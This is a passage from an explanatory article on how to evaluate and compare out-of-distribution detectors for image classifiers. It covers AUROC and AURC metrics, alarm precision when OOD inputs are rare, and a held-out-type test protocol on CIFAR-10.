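Novello, Dalmau and Andeol recomputed OpenOOD results for 18 detectors with $\delta = 1\%$. The correction usually lowered scores by one to two points. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the nearest-neighbor detector fell from 90.7% to 89.7%, and on ImageNet-200 far-OOD, ASH fell from 94.2% to 93.1%. These drops are as large as many of the gains reported in papers on combined detectors, and the researchers point out that new methods often lead by only a fraction of a point.

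A lead of one point may still be real. The correction lowers every detector's AUROC by a similar amount, and the leader in each of the six groups of OOD data stays the same. Detectors tested on the same ID images also share much of the error, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score alone. The corrected AUROC is a lower bound on a detector's performance, allowing for an unlucky set of ID images, which matters more to a safety regulator than to someone comparing two methods. It accounts only for the choice of ID images, not for retraining or new kinds of OOD data.

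The bound on false alarms should apply to a combined detector's total false alarm rate. Setting the merging rule, selecting the detectors and measuring the final rate also require separate sets of in-distribution (ID) images. A combination may need more ID data than a single detector, so in a fair comparison the single detector could use the extra data too.

### Whether flagging the classifier's own errors counts

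A detector that flags an ID image raises a false alarm by the usual definition, even if the classifier would have mislabeled the image. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that most research on OOD detection aims to prevent wrong answers but measures something else. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, instead tests whether a score identifies inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whatever the cause. The benchmark includes new classes, corrupted images, and unfamiliar varieties of known classes, such as a breed of ape missing from the training data.

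Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Sort $n$ inputs from least to most unusual, and let $r_k$ be the share of wrong answers among the first $k$. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k,$$

and lower is better. OOD inputs from new classes always count as wrong answers.

A made-up example with four inputs shows how much the two measures can differ. The table lists two detectors' rankings of the inputs, where 1 is the least unusual.

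| Input | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ID, correctly classified | 1 | 1 |
| ID, correctly classified | 3 | 2 |
| ID, misclassified | 2 | 4 |
| OOD | 4 | 3 |

Detector A ranks the OOD input above all three ID inputs, so its AUROC is 100%, while B's is 67%. But B ranks both correct answers below both wrong ones, so its AURC is better, at 21% compared with 33% for A.

When Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields in this way, the softmax baseline did best overall. Many newer methods may therefore be better at recognizing new classes without being better at preventing errors. Zhu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their own comparisons.

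For tests that concern only new classes, Jaeger and colleagues suggest removing the misclassified ID inputs so that they don't affect a detector's score. In the example above, both detectors would then have an AUROC of 100%. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do this and test the detection of misclassified ID inputs separately.

The choice of metric can decide whether a combination looks worthwhile. Adding the softmax baseline to a distance-based detector will probably raise extra alarms on ID images that the classifier gets wrong. These alarms count against the combination under the usual AUROC but in its favor under AURC. A researcher can avoid the dispute by reporting the share of inputs flagged in each of three groups: OOD inputs, misclassified ID inputs, and correctly classified ID inputs.

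AURC also reflects the classifier's accuracy, which matters if one of the methods changes the training. A change that makes the classifier worse can add errors that are easy to spot. A measure of only how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones would then improve, even though the system makes more mistakes.

### How many alarms are real

Benchmarks often contain about as many OOD images as ID images, or more. In use, OOD inputs may be rare. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, and the detector has detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

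$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A detector that catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution inputs would produce 90 real alarms and 495 false ones on a stream of 10,000 inputs of which 1% are OOD, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. In a balanced test, where half of the inputs are OOD, about 95% of its alarms would be real.

If adding a second detector raised the detection rate from 90% to 99% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the share of alarms that are real would fall from 15.4% to 14.3%. At a detection rate of 90%, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real.

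Few benchmarks report detection at a false alarm rate as low as 0.9%, and measuring it requires many in-distribution images. With 9,000 of them, that rate means about 81 false alarms, give or take 9, so the estimate is uncertain by about a tenth. AUROC is little help because less than 1% of the curve's width lies below that rate.

### A test protocol

These remedies fit together into one procedure. The example uses CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

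1. **Fix the terms in advance.** Write down the candidate detectors, the merging rules, the family of acceptance regions, the total false alarm rate (say 1%) and the expected share of OOD inputs. Decide whether alarms on misclassified ID images count as successes.
2. **Sort the OOD datasets by type.** CIFAR-10 has four: everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), digits (MNIST and SVHN), textures, and places. Remove mislabeled images that show an ID class.
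3. **Hold out one type.** Use the other three to choose both the combination and the best single detector, with the same number of trials and similar computing time.
4. **Split the ID images three ways.** Use one part to choose the methods, one to set each method's threshold at the agreed total false alarm rate, and one for the test.
5. **Test once on the held-out type.** Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each type, on at least five separately trained networks.
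6. **Report the details.** Give the detection rate for each type and the lowest of them, the false alarm rate with an upper bound, and the share of alarms that would be real. Give the difference between the two methods within each network, with a confidence interval.

Four types and five networks give 20 comparisons between the combination and the single detector. Each network appears in four of these comparisons, so they are not independent, and the confidence interval should treat each network as one unit. Apart from training the networks, the evaluation takes little computation. Novello and colleagues note that once the individual scores are available, testing all 378 pairs takes a few hours on an ordinary processor.
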